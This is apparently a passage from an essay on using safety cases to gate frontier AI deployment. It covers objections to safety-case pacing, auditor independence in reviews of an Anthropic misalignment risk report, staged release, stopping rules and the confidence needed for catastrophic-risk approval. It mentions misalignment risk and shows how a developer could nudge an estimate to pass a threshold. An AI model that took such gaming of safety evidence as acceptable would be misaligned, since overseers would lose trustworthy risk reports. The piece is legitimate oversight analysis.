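The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, published an objection in November. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that blocking only dangerous deployments would be a mistake, even if a company could always tell whether a deployment would directly cause harm. Thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model even if the company never released it. Waiting until a model is dangerous may also leave too little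 time to stop. Other companies or countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would show that a company is serious.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on unprincipled judgements, and companies under pressure to continue will get approval for dangerous models. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover would prefer direct limits for now, such as a six-month delay before companies can use new models for AI research, or a cap on the computing power they devote to it.

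The first objection is strongest against a gate that covers only deployment. OpenAI's guidelines also apply during training and include the security of the systems around the model. A safety case could also include a claim about theft. But none of this does much to keep a developer from stopping too late, unless it sets its limit well before the point of danger.

The second objection is harder to answer. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found only weak support for the claims that mattered in deployment, and declined to put numbers on the evidence. A network would not remove the pressure that worries Westover. If the shop needed 92% to deploy, it could raise its estimate of the chance that conditions match from 80% to 90%, which would increase the result from 91.1% to 92.5%, and nobody could prove before deployment that 90% was too high.

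Explicit numbers do make such a change easier to find. A reviewer could see that the entry had changed, ask for the evidence, and calculate that the decision depended on it. This is difficult with words alone. For example, in April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. Numbers would help most if someone other than the developer supplied the important entries and the limit were made public before the results came in.

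Auditors also need enough access and independence to object. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's later review of AI research risks drew on extensive private data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. The later terms suit a deployment gate much better, because the public would at least know when a company had withheld something.

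Direct limits avoid arguments about probabilities, but they delay safe systems as well as dangerous ones, and somebody still has to judge when to lift them. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters for deciding the pace of development and wants a better science of risk assessment. Direct limits can also be combined with a requirement for an approved safety case. The evidence so far supports using a safety case as one way to stop a deployment, but not treating its approval as proof that the deployment is safe.

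### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The accuracy a network needs depends on the decision. To choose the next test, the shop only needs to know which doubt is most worth resolving. If every estimated value of information were twice the true value, the ranking would be the same, although the shop might pay too much for the top-ranked test.

Errors in the probabilities also tend to matter less when comparing two versions of a system, because some errors affect both. If each version has the same chance, u, of failing because of an unlisted problem, both probabilities of safety are multiplied by 1 − u, and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the new version has a tool or an ability that introduces new problems. The comparison also shows only which version is safer, and both may be too dangerous to deploy.

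Staged release needs more than a ranking, because each stage exposes people to the system. The network can help decide how large the first stage should be and which observations would justify the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression, from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then to public release with protections against misuse. The early stages are useful only if they can reveal problems that would matter later.

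A stopping rule should be simple enough to apply without argument. The shop might withdraw its agent if it finds four wrongful refunds in the first 10,000 conversations. A safe agent, which makes fewer than one wrongful refund per 10,000 conversations, would trigger the rule less than 2% of the time. An agent that makes one per 1,300 would trigger it about 95% of the time, and stopping at the fourth refund would limit the loss to £800. These figures assume that wrongful refunds are independent and that staff recognise every one at once. If staff notice only half, the second agent would trigger the rule about 54% of the time.

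Approval is much harder to justify where the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose a regulator will accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe during a deployment, and the chance is 1 in 10 if the safety case is wrong. Even if there were no risk when the case is right, the probability that it is wrong could be no more than 1 in 100,000, so the assessor would need 99.999% confidence in it. Expert estimates that differ by 17 percentage points cannot support that level of confidence.

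The same estimates could still justify refusing to deploy. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 even on the most favourable estimates that experts can defend, it is a thousand times the limit, and more precise estimates would not change the decision. The developer would then have to change the system or its use. Reducing the risk in the bad case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, for instance by keeping the model away from critical systems, would lower the required confidence to 99.9%. That is still more confidence than any of the networks built for AI so far can justify.
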